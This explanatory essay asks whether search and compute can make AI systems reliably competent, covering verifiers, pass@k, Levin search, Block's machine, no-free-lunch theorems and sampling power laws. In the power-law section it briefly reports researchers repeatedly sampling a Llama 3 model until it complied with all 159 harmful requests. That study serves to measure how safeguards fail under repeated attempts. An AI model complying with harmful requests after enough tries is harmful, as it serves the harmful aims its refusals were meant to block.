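# Can unlimited compute and search make AI systems reliably competent?

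## Search, budgets and competence: the terms of the question

Search, one of the oldest methods in artificial intelligence, produces candidate solutions to a problem, checks each one, and keeps those that pass. A computer can produce candidates by listing every possibility in order, by sampling a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a text), or by growing a tree of partial solutions. Chess programs have used search since the 1950s, and language-model systems that draft several programs or proofs and test them also use it, with a different source of candidates. The computing power used to build such systems and the power available to run them have both grown enormously, which raises the question of whether enough search could make an AI system reliably good at a kind of task, or whether the system also needs insight into the problem's structure.

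### The working parts

Suppose a programmer wants a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list of numbers, so that the list 4, 9, 7 gives 7. She writes ten lists with the right answer for each, and has a computer search for a program that gets all ten right. The *proposer* produces the candidate programs. It could be a routine that generates all short programs in order of length, or a language model that reads her request and writes code. The *checker* decides which candidates to accept. Here it runs each program on the ten lists and accepts it if every output matches her answer.

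The distinction between generating solutions and testing them is old. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the published version of their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) held that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions, and that solving it means generating something that passes the test. They added that having a test does not guarantee having a good generator. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate, but they knew of no person or machine that could generate only winning moves.

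Terms vary in the current literature. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) refers to a "Proposer-Verifier pair". Scientific American's *Do Chatbots Just Need More Time to ‘Think’?* also uses "verifier", and gives the simple example of a program that runs generated code to see if it works. Other checkers include software that confirms each step of a formal proof, a trained model that assigns scores, and a human judge. Amanda Bertsch, a computer scientist whom the magazine interviewed, pointed out that all of them need a knowable right answer, or at least an objective way to compare two options. A translation or a poem is much harder to check in this way than a list of numbers.

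Checkers also make mistakes. A program that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last entry will pass all ten tests if none of the test lists repeats its largest number. Given 9, 9, 4, it returns 9, but the right answer is 4. The chance that a checker accepts a wrong candidate is its *false-positive rate*.

Search uses computation. *Training compute* is the computation used once to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Inference compute* is what the finished model uses each time it works on a task. Because training happens once and serves every later use, Rybin (2026) notes in *Compute Allocation for AI Discovery and Search* that the best split between the two depends on how often people will run the system. A chess engine that will play many games justifies more training than a system that will run only a couple of times on one scientific problem. Rybin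 counts the computation used by exact tools, such as compilers, solvers and proof checkers, separately, because a system may improve through more execution and checking while the model stays the same. In the example, running the ten tests would belong to this third category.

Inference compute for language models is usually measured in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the number of tokens generated and the number of reasoning paths explored as the two common measures. A *token budget* caps what a model may read and write while it works on one task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count input, output and reasoning tokens alike, so a model that rereads its own long notes uses up its budget. They exclude the tokens of any second model that grades the answers.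 One way to enforce a cap is to cut off a model's reasoning at a set length and make it give its current best answer, as Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did in *s1*.

A model can use the same budget in different ways. Suppose the programmer allows 100,000 tokens and a draft takes about 2,000. The model could write fifty programs independently, which is *parallel search*. Or it could write one program, check which tests failed, and keep revising until the budget runs out, which is *serial search*. Muennighoff and colleagues distinguish the two by whether later computations depend on earlier ones, as they do in serial search. Parallel search needs a way to choose the final answer, so *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes it as a set of candidates together with a selection mechanism. The two are often combined, for instance by writing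 ten independent drafts and then revising the best two over several rounds.

The feedback a model gets during the search also matters. McFadyen and colleagues distinguish a condition in which the model is told after each submission whether it was correct from one in which it is told only that its answer was saved. A programmer whose ten tests run automatically is in the first situation, while someone who asks a model for legal advice is usually in the second, where the model has to check its own answers.

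### Competence and reliability

*Competence* is the ability to solve new tasks of a kind dependably, which takes more than finding one program that works. Philosophers have long studied the difference between a single success and an ability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) collects the standard cases. Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and cannot repeat it. Alfred Mele considered someone who rolls a six with a fair die. This person was able to roll a six in the thin sense that they did it, but they had no control over the outcome. Romy Jaster's "success view" is one proposal that handles such cases. In simplified form, the view is that an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which it intends to act.

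Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the idea to AI. They argue that, roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and they take no position on whether models are agents. They observe that what counts as the model is partly conventional, since a language model never runs without surrounding software, and they suggest including whatever stays fixed across all evaluations of it. On this view, a search system's competence belongs to a particular combination of proposer, checker and budget, and may disappear when one of them changes. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the effective capabilities of models that reason at length before answering can improve after development as users allocate more computation to them.

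The phrase "of a kind" also limits what a test can show. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether a man named Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If the test uses Yuan dynasty vases, a good score is evidence of his ability with Ming vases only so far as the two are alike. Similarly, when a system finds correct programs for short list-processing tasks, that is evidence of its competence at such tasks, and it takes a further argument to conclude that the system can maintain a bank's software. Simon Kittle, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls an ability more *global* the wider the range of circumstances in which its owner can exercise it, and more *local* the narrower the range.

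*Reliability* is the share of tasks and runs in which the system delivers the right answer. If a system runs its full search five times on each of 100 programming tasks and delivers a correct program in 400 of the 500 runs, its reliability on those tasks is 80 percent. A system can generate a correct answer and still deliver a wrong one. Fifty drafts of the second-largest function may include one correct program and three wrong ones that also pass the ten tests, and the system may deliver one of the wrong ones. The task would still count as solved under *coverage*, which is the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Researchers usually write coverage as pass@k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as a sign of solutions that a system can produce but does not produce consistently.

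Systems with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they solve each task. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a worked example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. One system solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. Another solves nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four. Both could have a success rate of 60 percent. A user can learn which tasks to give the first system, but can't rely on the second for any task. With a sound checker to identify correct answers, however, the second system may be the better proposer, because repeated attempts will produce correct answers to nine tasks instead of six.

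Some researchers require more for reliability than a high average success rate. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines it as reproducible success across repeated executions and measures the fraction of tasks that succeed every time. Success on all of k attempts is written pass^k, which is easily confused with pass@k, success on at least one of k attempts. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, reports both measures and cautions that a system whose answers agree from run to run may be repeating the same error.

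*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability more broadly, borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limited harm when something goes wrong. It deliberately keeps all four separate from accuracy. Its measure of consistent outcomes averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. This value is 0 for a task the system completes half the time and 1 for a task it always completes or always fails, so a system that fails every task is perfectly consistent. The simpler definition, the share of delivered answers that are right, wouldn't count such a system as reliable, but it doesn't measure how bad the wrong answers are or whether anyone could have predicted them.

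In research papers, "capability" can mean something weaker than competence. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses the word for whether any of the responses a model can generate is correct, with a practical threshold of between one success in a hundred tries and one in a thousand. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires a success probability well above zero, to exclude "lucky guesses".

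### Two senses of insight

In discussions of search, insight most often means knowledge of a problem's structure that reduces how many candidates one has to try. Newell and Simon illustrate it with the equation

AX + B = CX + D

One could try to solve AX + B = CX + D by proposing random values for X and substituting each into the equation. Substitution would show whether a value was correct, but the search might never end. A better generator uses the fact that subtracting the same quantity from both sides leaves the solution unchanged. It subtracts CX and B from both sides, then divides by A − C, and reaches X = (D − B)/(A − C) without trying any wrong values (provided A and C differ). Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search does not measure the amount of intelligence. They noted that strong chess grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred branches of play, while the programs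 of their day sometimes explored a million.

This kind of insight is possible only when the solutions follow a pattern. If they are scattered at random among the candidates, every proposer's success depends on luck. Knowledge of the pattern need not come from a human. A language model trained on a lot of code will try sorting the list early on, and that tendency, stored in its parameters, is insight in this sense. The contrast between compute and insight is therefore less sharp than it seems, because training compute is one way to acquire insight.

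People also use "competence" to mean understanding that a person can explain and reuse. Such understanding and the ability to perform can each exist without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope but may still know how to ski and be able to teach it. A search, by contrast, may return a correct formal proof that no mathematician can yet explain.

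People often claim that a task "needs insight" without saying what they mean by insight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, listed mathematical and scientific problems that require "novel insight" among the tasks that most experts thought general-purpose AI could not perform, but did not define the term. Mathematical results later that year made that judgement out of date. However, the fact that an AI system solved a problem does not show how many candidate solutions it tried, or whether readers can take an idea from the solution and use it elsewhere.

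### Three claims that can come apart

The thought that enough compute and search will produce competence combines several claims, and a person can hold some of them without the others.

The *existence claim* is that enough search finds a solution if there is one. This is hard to deny for a routine that lists all programs in order of length, since it must eventually reach a correct one, although a checker still has to recognise it. The claim is less obvious for a proposer that covers only part of the space. A language model might find most useful programs with little compute but never write certain others.

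The *affordability claim* is that the necessary search fits within a realistic budget of money and time. Newell and Simon accepted the existence claim for chess but rejected this one. They knew of no theoretical barrier to good chess by brute force, but they warned against relying on it because the number of lines of play grows exponentially with depth. A similar worry applies to parallel sampling from language models. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) says that once the easy problems are solved, each new one often takes exponentially more compute. Asking what *unlimited* compute could do sets affordability aside, but the budget still matters when interpreting any failed run, because a failure under a small budget may mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

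The *trust and transfer claim* is that users can rely on the answer they receive, and that the ability carries over to new tasks. A programmer may agree that the search takes little compute and still reject this claim, because ten tests are too few to expose the program that mishandles repeated numbers. A mathematician may trust any proof that a sound proof checker accepts but doubt that anyone has the resources to find the proof that matters. An answer can also be trustworthy without the ability transferring. A verified proof of one theorem may be beyond reasonable doubt, yet the system that found it may face the next theorem with the same proposer and budget, and be no more likely to succeed than before.

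## What unlimited search guarantees and what it costs

The claim that enough search finds a solution if one exists has a short proof for the simplest kind of search. Anything a computer can store, such as a program or a formal proof, is a finite string of zeros and ones. A routine can list these strings in order of length, starting with 0 and 1, then 00, 01, 10 and 11. Every string has a definite place in the list, so if one of them solves the problem, and the checker always finishes and never makes a mistake, the search reaches a solution after a finite number of checks. The routine needs no knowledge of the subject. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, note that one could prove a theorem by going through all possible proofs "without ever having to study any math".

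The difficulty is the number of candidates. A forty-character line of code takes up 320 bits in a common encoding, and there are about 4 × 10^96 bit strings of that length or shorter, far more than the around 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

When no solution exists, the search never reports failure. The list has no end, so however many strings have been rejected, a later one might be the solution. A limit on the length of solutions removes this problem. For example, there are finitely many ways to fill in a Sudoku grid, so a program that had tried them all could report that none works. Mathematicians usually have no such limit for proofs. They could search for a proof and a disproof of a statement at the same time, but both searches might run forever. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that, in any consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic, some statements have neither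 a proof nor a disproof.

### Levin's universal search

Listing answers directly is wasteful when a short program can produce a long answer. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin showed how to search through programs instead. The search runs each program on the problem and passes its output to the checker. Some programs never stop, so the search has to divide its time among them instead of finishing one before starting the next.

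In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter (2002) gives each program that is l bits long a fraction 2^−l of the computing time, so a 3-bit program gets an eighth and a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024. The programs use a code in which none is the beginning of another, which keeps the fractions from adding up to more than one. A single processor can do this in phases. In phase i, it runs every program shorter than i bits for 2^i × 2^−l steps, so each program gets twice as many steps as in the phase before.

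Now suppose that some program of L bits solves the problem in t steps, including the time to check its output. It will have had its t steps by the time the whole search has used 2^L × t. This gives Levin's bound:

search time ≤ 2^L × t

The search may stop earlier if another program produces a correct answer first. Nobody has to know which program is the solver or prove that it works, because the checker tests the answer itself. But the checker may have to test the outputs of many programs, so Hutter adds that the method is effective only when checking is fast.

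*The program is still there* treats this as the standard upper bound on program search, and relates it to a measure that adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time. → 

Kt = L + log₂ t

On the measure in *The program is still there* (2026), adding one bit to a program's length counts the same as doubling its running time. A 100-bit program that finishes in one step therefore scores the same as a 20-bit program that needs 2^80 steps.

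The factor 2^L depends on the solver and stays the same as the problem grows. If the best method for planning delivery routes is L bits long, the search is at most 2^L times slower than that method, whether there are ten stops or ten thousand, apart from the time spent checking answers. In this sense, Levin search is as fast as the best specialised method up to a constant factor, which *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* says "may be huge".

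Suppose a solver is 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, and needs only one step to run. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, may need 2^100 steps to find it, which would take about 40,000 years. If the searcher already has 40 bits of relevant knowledge, only 60 bits remain to guess, and the search takes about one second.

| Bits left to guess | Longest search time at 10^18 steps a second |
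|---|---|
| 300 | about 6 × 10^64 years |
| 100 | about 40,000 years |
| 80 | about 14 days |
| 60 | about 1 second |
| 40 | about 1 millionth of a second |

Faster hardware helps much less than knowledge does. A computer a thousand times faster would shorten the 40,000 years to 40, but about ten bits of knowledge would do the same.

Hutter found a way to avoid the large multiplying factor. His algorithm spends a tenth of its time looking for proofs that some program correctly solves the problem within a certain time. It spends another tenth working out those time limits, and the rest running the fastest program found so far. For large problems it is at most about five times slower than any program with such a proof, provided the time limit is quick to compute. But it also adds a fixed delay, and Hutter calls such constants "tremendous". The delay includes a factor of 2 raised to the length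 of the proof, which is over 10^300 for a proof of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters of text).

Restricted versions of the search are more practical. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* reports that variants of Levin search solved small machine-learning problems that traditional methods had failed to solve. Searching a narrower set of programs is faster, but someone has to choose a set that still contains a program that solves the problem.

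### Learning as a way to shorten search

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, saw in the 1980s that experience could reduce the factor 2^L. If many successful programs contain the same forty lines of code, the searcher can give those lines a short name. Every program that uses them then becomes shorter, and the search reaches it sooner. Mathematicians similarly name a theorem and cite it instead of proving it again.

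Achille and Soatto extend this idea to language models. A model gives each possible line of reasoning h a probability, ν(h), and the length of h in bits is ℓ(h) = −log₂ ν(h). A solution with a probability of 1/1,024 is therefore 10 bits long. If it takes T(h) steps to write out, the cost of finding it is

τ(h) = T(h) / ν(h) = 2^ℓ(h) × T(h)

which has the same form as Levin's bound. They show that a well-organised search finds the solution in at most about twice this time. Sampling whole attempts until one succeeds can take far longer, because a single attempt may never end, so the search should keep several attempts open and divide its time among them.

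Training on a dataset D changes the probabilities. Write ℓ(h|D) for the length of the same solution afterwards. Dividing the old cost by the new one cancels T(h) and leaves

speed-up = 2^(ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D))

The exponent is the number of bits that training has saved, which is the information that the data share with the solution. Each shared bit therefore doubles the speed of the search. In the earlier example, training data that shared 40 bits with the solution would make the search about a trillion times faster. Similarly, ten bits of useful advice in a prompt make the search about a thousand times faster, and a complete plan leaves only the time needed to carry it out.

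Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the equation follows easily from this definition of cost. It also can't be used to make practical forecasts, because nobody can generally compute how much information a dataset shares with an undiscovered solution. It is useful because it makes precise how knowledge and search can replace each other.

Their second result limits how much learning from past tasks can speed up future ones. If past and future tasks come independently from the same process, past tasks can help only by revealing something about that process. The logarithm of the speed-up therefore cannot exceed the length of the shortest program that describes the process. Learning soon stops helping if the process is simple, and continues to help only if the world contains an unlimited supply of reusable facts, some common and many rare. Achille and Soatto assume that human text has this property,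 and cite measurements of text in support. Under that assumption, tasks with longer solutions gain more from training.

### Success without learning

The same equation implies that if developers reward a system only for correct answers and let it compute without a time limit, it can earn the full reward by trying everything. The system must be able to run any program, but learning about the tasks would not increase its reward. Achille and Soatto call such a system a *savant*. Their example is chess, where a search through all possible continuations would eventually find the best move without any training.

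How much a system must learn depends on how much time it has. To finish within B steps, it needs at least log₂ τ(h) − log₂ B bits of relevant information. The 100-bit solver needs about 40 bits to finish in one second, about 20 to finish in two weeks, and none to finish in 40,000 years. Achille and Soatto therefore propose subtracting a penalty for time from the reward, and note that many reasoning models are already trained with something similar. They would measure intelligence by success per unit of time or compute, which is related to François Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system acquires skills.

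Soatto, in *Intelligence isn't about parameter count. It's about time*, makes the stronger claim that AI models become less insightful as they grow. The theorem does not establish this, because it shows only that a system with enough time *need not* learn, and a real system may still learn in training. The falling curve in Achille and Soatto's paper illustrates their theory and is not based on measurements. For a task that requires 300 bits, no possible computer could come near the savant's budget, so a system would still need to learn. Soatto also accepts that training already penalizes time to some extent, and that there is no single model size at which brute force takes over.

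A savant with unlimited compute and a perfect checker would solve every new task that has a solution. It would therefore be competent without insight, but not with any realistic amount of compute.

All these results assume that the system has a checker that correctly evaluates any candidate. Achille and Soatto call this setting "admittedly narrow" and leave aside tasks where the system must learn what counts as a good answer. A reliable score is less useful than a pass or fail for deciding when to stop, because the highest possible score may be unknown. In some cases, there is a rule for when to stop if the likely gains can be predicted. Suppose each further attempt deducts 1 point from the final result and has an even chance of scoring 10 or 0. Another attempt is worth making only while the best score so far is below 8, since at 8 the expected gain is half of 2, which equals the deduction.

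### Block's machine and the limits of memory

Philosophers have also asked whether a machine without insight could behave exactly like an intelligent one. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Block imagined a team of programmers listing every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeping those in which one side always replies sensibly. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line.

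The machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, yet Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever reply beforehand. In search terms, the programmers checked the candidates in an enormous enumeration, and the machine looks up the results. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

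The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. He considered a test of 100 sentences with 10^15 meaningful choices for each, which allows 10^1500 conversations. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. He also suggested ways to shrink it, such as storing a single reply to each remark or using a vocabulary of 850 words, but he admitted that these changes only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

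Cosmological arguments suggest that no observable process can involve more than about 10^122 bits. Even a lookup table with only one reply to each remark would exceed that limit at the judge's ninth remark if the judge could choose from 10^15 remarks at each turn. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) uses the age of the universe to estimate the longest test a machine using such a table could pass, and shows that allowing for communication time shortens the estimate.

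So a machine of ordinary size that passes a long and varied test cannot be using a complete table. It must use regularities that let a small program handle a vast number of conversations. On this reply, Block's point about logical possibility stands, but success within physical limits is evidence of structure inside the machine. The evidence is stronger for longer and more varied tests, because a machine might pass a short test with predictable questions using a modest table and a few tricks.

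Block anticipated part of this reply. Newell and Simon described the task of intelligence as averting the exponential growth of search, and Block considered adding that condition to the definition of intelligence. If it means avoiding exponential growth altogether, he argued, humans may fail it too, since their minds may only postpone the growth. If postponing it for long enough is sufficient, some version of his machine might qualify. He also pointed out that anyone who adds the condition already accepts that internal processes matter. His argument challenges a definition of intelligence and gives no reason to expect brute force to succeed with realistic amounts of compute.

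### The no-free-lunch theorems

Some researchers have drawn a more pessimistic lesson about general search from *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997). The paper considers methods that choose a candidate, learn its score, and use the scores so far to choose the next. It proves that any two such methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems, if they are compared after trying the same number of different candidates. A method that always moves towards better scores does no better on this average than one that always moves towards worse scores.

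For example, suppose there are four candidates, each either correct or incorrect, which makes sixteen possible problems. A searcher tries the first candidate and finds it incorrect, which leaves eight possible problems. Each remaining candidate is correct in four of those eight. The first result therefore doesn't indicate which candidate is more likely to be correct, so no rule for choosing the next one can improve the odds.

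In such conditions, Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the average number of tries as (N + 1)/(n + 1), where N is the number of candidates and n is the number of solutions. With a million candidates and one solution, every method needs about 500,000 tries on average.

The average includes every possible way of assigning scores, and almost all of these have no pattern, but real problems usually do. If a cook adds slightly more salt, the soup tastes slightly different, and the cook can use that to improve the recipe. Igel and Toussaint describe when the theorem holds for a set of equally likely problems. It holds exactly when every way of shuffling the scores among the candidates produces a problem in the set. Limiting how sharply scores can change between neighbouring candidates is enough to break this condition, and so is limiting the number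 of local optima, which are candidates that score better than all their neighbours.

Sets that meet the condition are also rare. In the four-candidate case, only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets of problems meet it, and the share shrinks quickly as problems grow. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) also stresses that the set of all functions contains many "unnatural" ones that would never arise in practice.

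If the condition fails, one method can be better than another, but the failure does not show which. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) argues that there is no formal reason to expect a method to do well without an argument that it suits the problems it will meet. Wolpert and Macready had similarly observed that performance depends on how well a method is "aligned" with the problems it faces. The theorems thus support a modest claim about insight, which is that a proposer can beat blind search only if something, such as its design or training, fits it to the problems.

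Levin search does not contradict this, because it only bounds the running time relative to the best solver's, multiplied by the factor 2^L. If a problem has no pattern, the shortest solver may have to contain the answer itself, and the bound is then no better than trying every answer.

### P versus NP

Some problems have patterns and a fast checker, but nobody knows a fast way to solve them. The P versus NP problem, still open in December 2026, is whether every problem with a fast checker also has a fast way to solve it. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in *polynomial* time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. At size 100, the polynomial n² is 10,000, while the exponential 2^n is about 10^30.

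Sudoku on grids of any size belongs to NP. The question of whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols does too, since a computer can check each line of a proof quickly. Both problems are *NP-complete*, which means a polynomial method for either would yield one for every problem in NP.

If P equals NP, any problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. Kurt Gödel recognized the importance of this for mathematics in a letter to John von Neumann. If the method were fast in practice, a computer could find a proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length. If some L-bit program solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, Levin search also does so whenever a solution exists, because its slowdown factor of about 2^L is a constant. Computer scientists would then have had a polynomial-time method since 1973 without knowing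 that it was one. The method could still be useless in practice, since 2^L may be enormous and the polynomial's exponent may be high. A proof that P equals NP would therefore leave open whether the search is feasible with realistic amounts of compute.

Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ. A proof of that would show that no algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. The result would concern only the worst cases as problems grow without limit, so the cases people care about could still be easy. It also wouldn't mean that human mathematicians have an advantage over machines. Factoring large numbers appears to be hard for both people and ordinary computers.

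A problem can be hard for one kind of search and easy for another. A well-studied example is the puzzle of putting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no more than one pigeon in each. Researchers have proved that large classes of algorithms, which work through the possible placements by logical steps, need exponential time to establish that this is impossible. A person or a program can establish it quickly by counting the pigeons and holes. The difficulty comes from the search method, and a proof that P differs from NP would not reveal which other hard problems have a similar shortcut.

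## Repeated attempts: how success grows with the number of tries

The simplest search with a language model is to give it the same task many times, starting afresh each time, until the checker accepts an answer. Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of being correct and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two both fail with probability (1 − p)², and k all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

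1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, is 1 percent, then 69 attempts give a 50 percent chance of at least one correct answer, 100 give 63 percent and 300 give 95 percent. The first correct answer takes 1/p attempts on average, or 100 in this case, so halving p doubles the average number of attempts needed. Each further attempt multiplies the chance of failure by the same factor, so on a single task that chance shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts.

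### Ten thousand attempts per problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how many more problems a model can solve just by making more attempts. It used five sets of tasks: school word problems (GSM8K), harder competition mathematics (MATH), mathematics problems written for the proof checker Lean (MiniF2F-MATH), programming contests (CodeContests) and real bug reports from software projects (SWE-bench Lite). Two of Meta's Llama 3 models made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in the first four sets. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, where one attempt is a whole session of reading and editing files.

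Coverage rose on all five. DeepSeek's model fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43 percent with a single attempt. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek's model also cost less than one with OpenAI's GPT-4o ($10.80 against $39 for the whole set) and fixed more of the bugs (29.6 percent against 24 percent). Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are dated, but the arithmetic behind them applies to any model.

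Very weak models gained the most in relative terms. Google's Gemma-2B went from 0.02 to 7.1 percent on CodeContests, and the tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27 to 57 percent on MATH. The Pythia figure needs some caution because MATH answers are graded only on the final result, and with 10,000 tries a model could easily guess some of them. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct GSM8K solutions and found the reasoning sound in over 90 percent, but those came from a much larger model working on easier problems.

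For several models, each tenfold increase in attempts added a roughly constant number of percentage points over a wide range. The researchers fitted most curves with the formula

coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are constants chosen for each model and task. Some curves, such as one of Llama's on MiniF2F-MATH, did not follow it closely.

### Why coverage follows a power law

This growth is much slower than the formula for a single task suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reexamined the data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found that the failure rate fell exponentially on each task. The average rate falls more slowly because p varies widely between tasks. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the tasks with p far above 1/k and has probably not solved those with p far below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share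 of tasks with p below 1/k.

Suppose, for example, that the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging the chance of failure over all tasks gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1)

Nine attempts leave 10 percent of the tasks unsolved, 99 leave 1 percent and 999 leave 0.1 percent. If every task instead had a ½ chance of success per attempt, which is the same average, ten attempts would leave only 0.1 percent unsolved.

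More generally, suppose that near zero the density of tasks is c × p^(α−1), where a smaller α means that more of the tasks are nearly hopeless. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation that substitutes z = pk in the integral. For large k, the result is

unsolved share ≈ c × Γ(α) × k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant once α is known. This is a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: if coverage follows a power law at large k, the tasks must have this kind of distribution near p = 0.

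*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2025) derives the same law by drawing each task's chance of failure from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Fitting the law to three models' MATH results gave an exponent of about 0.35. At that exponent, halving the share of unsolved problems takes about seven times as many attempts, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 720 times as many.

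The exponent depends on the collection of tasks as well as the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers deliberately include tasks of varying difficulty. They also examined results from other researchers, who repeatedly tried to make a Llama 3 model comply with 159 harmful requests. Every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no nearly hopeless cases to slow the rise in the average, and success rose faster than any power law.

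Extending such curves beyond the number of attempts actually made is risky. According to *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026), n attempts per task determine only n averages of the distribution (those of p, p² and so on up to p^n), however many tasks there are. Different distributions can agree on all of these averages and still predict different coverage at larger k. For example, Levi also tried a second formula, in which later attempts become less and less independent of earlier ones. It matched the curves well, as the Beta model did, but for Gemma-2B on MATH the limit of coverage was 80 percent under the second formula and 93 percent under the Beta model.

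### When more tries add nothing

If p is zero, the formula gives zero for every k. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that coverage therefore approaches 1 minus the share of tasks with p = 0, and more tries cannot raise it above that limit. As Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually solve every task, but common settings prevent this. A token limit excludes solutions that are too long, and many systems discard the least likely next words at each step, which excludes any solution that needs one of them.

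Eight Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts each, perhaps because they had seen little code in training. Such a result can't distinguish a zero chance of success per attempt (p) from a very small one. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) calculates that 1,024 failures in a row show only that p is probably below about 0.29 percent. A task with p of 0.1 percent would produce such a run more than a third of the time. On a limited budget, the distinction often doesn't matter, since a p of one in a trillion is as useless as zero. In either case, the remedy is to change the proposer, for example by training it further or giving it a hint.

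More tries can also add little when the attempts share a cause of failure. Suppose a model writes one plan and then fifty programs that follow it. If the plan is wrong half the time and no program can succeed with a wrong plan, coverage cannot exceed 50 percent, even with a million programs. Attempts that each start from scratch avoid this. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 MATH problems, repeated in five sessions. After accounting for each problem's difficulty, they found almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem (a correlation of about 0.0007).

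Differences in difficulty have a similar effect on averages, though, because a hard problem is hard on every attempt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from Brown and colleagues' data, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved MATH problems 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96 percent of them. At the measured rates, ten attempts solve only 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to another model may not help much. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80, so the two models largely failed on the same problems.

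### From coverage to a delivered answer

High coverage helps a user only if the system delivers one of the correct candidates. On MATH, Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer, choosing the answer a trained model scored highest, and combining the two. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts instead of 100, coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. The selection method that improved the most went from answering 40.50 percent of problems correctly to 41.41 percent.

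Bay and Yearick explain that voting stops improving because, with enough attempts, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. If the model gives the correct answer 20 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 30 percent of the time, a vote among five attempts will sometimes come out right, but a vote among a thousand almost never will. Coverage on the same problem meanwhile approaches certainty. A correct answer given 20 percent of the time can still win if each wrong answer is less common, so the outcome depends on how the errors are distributed as well as on p.

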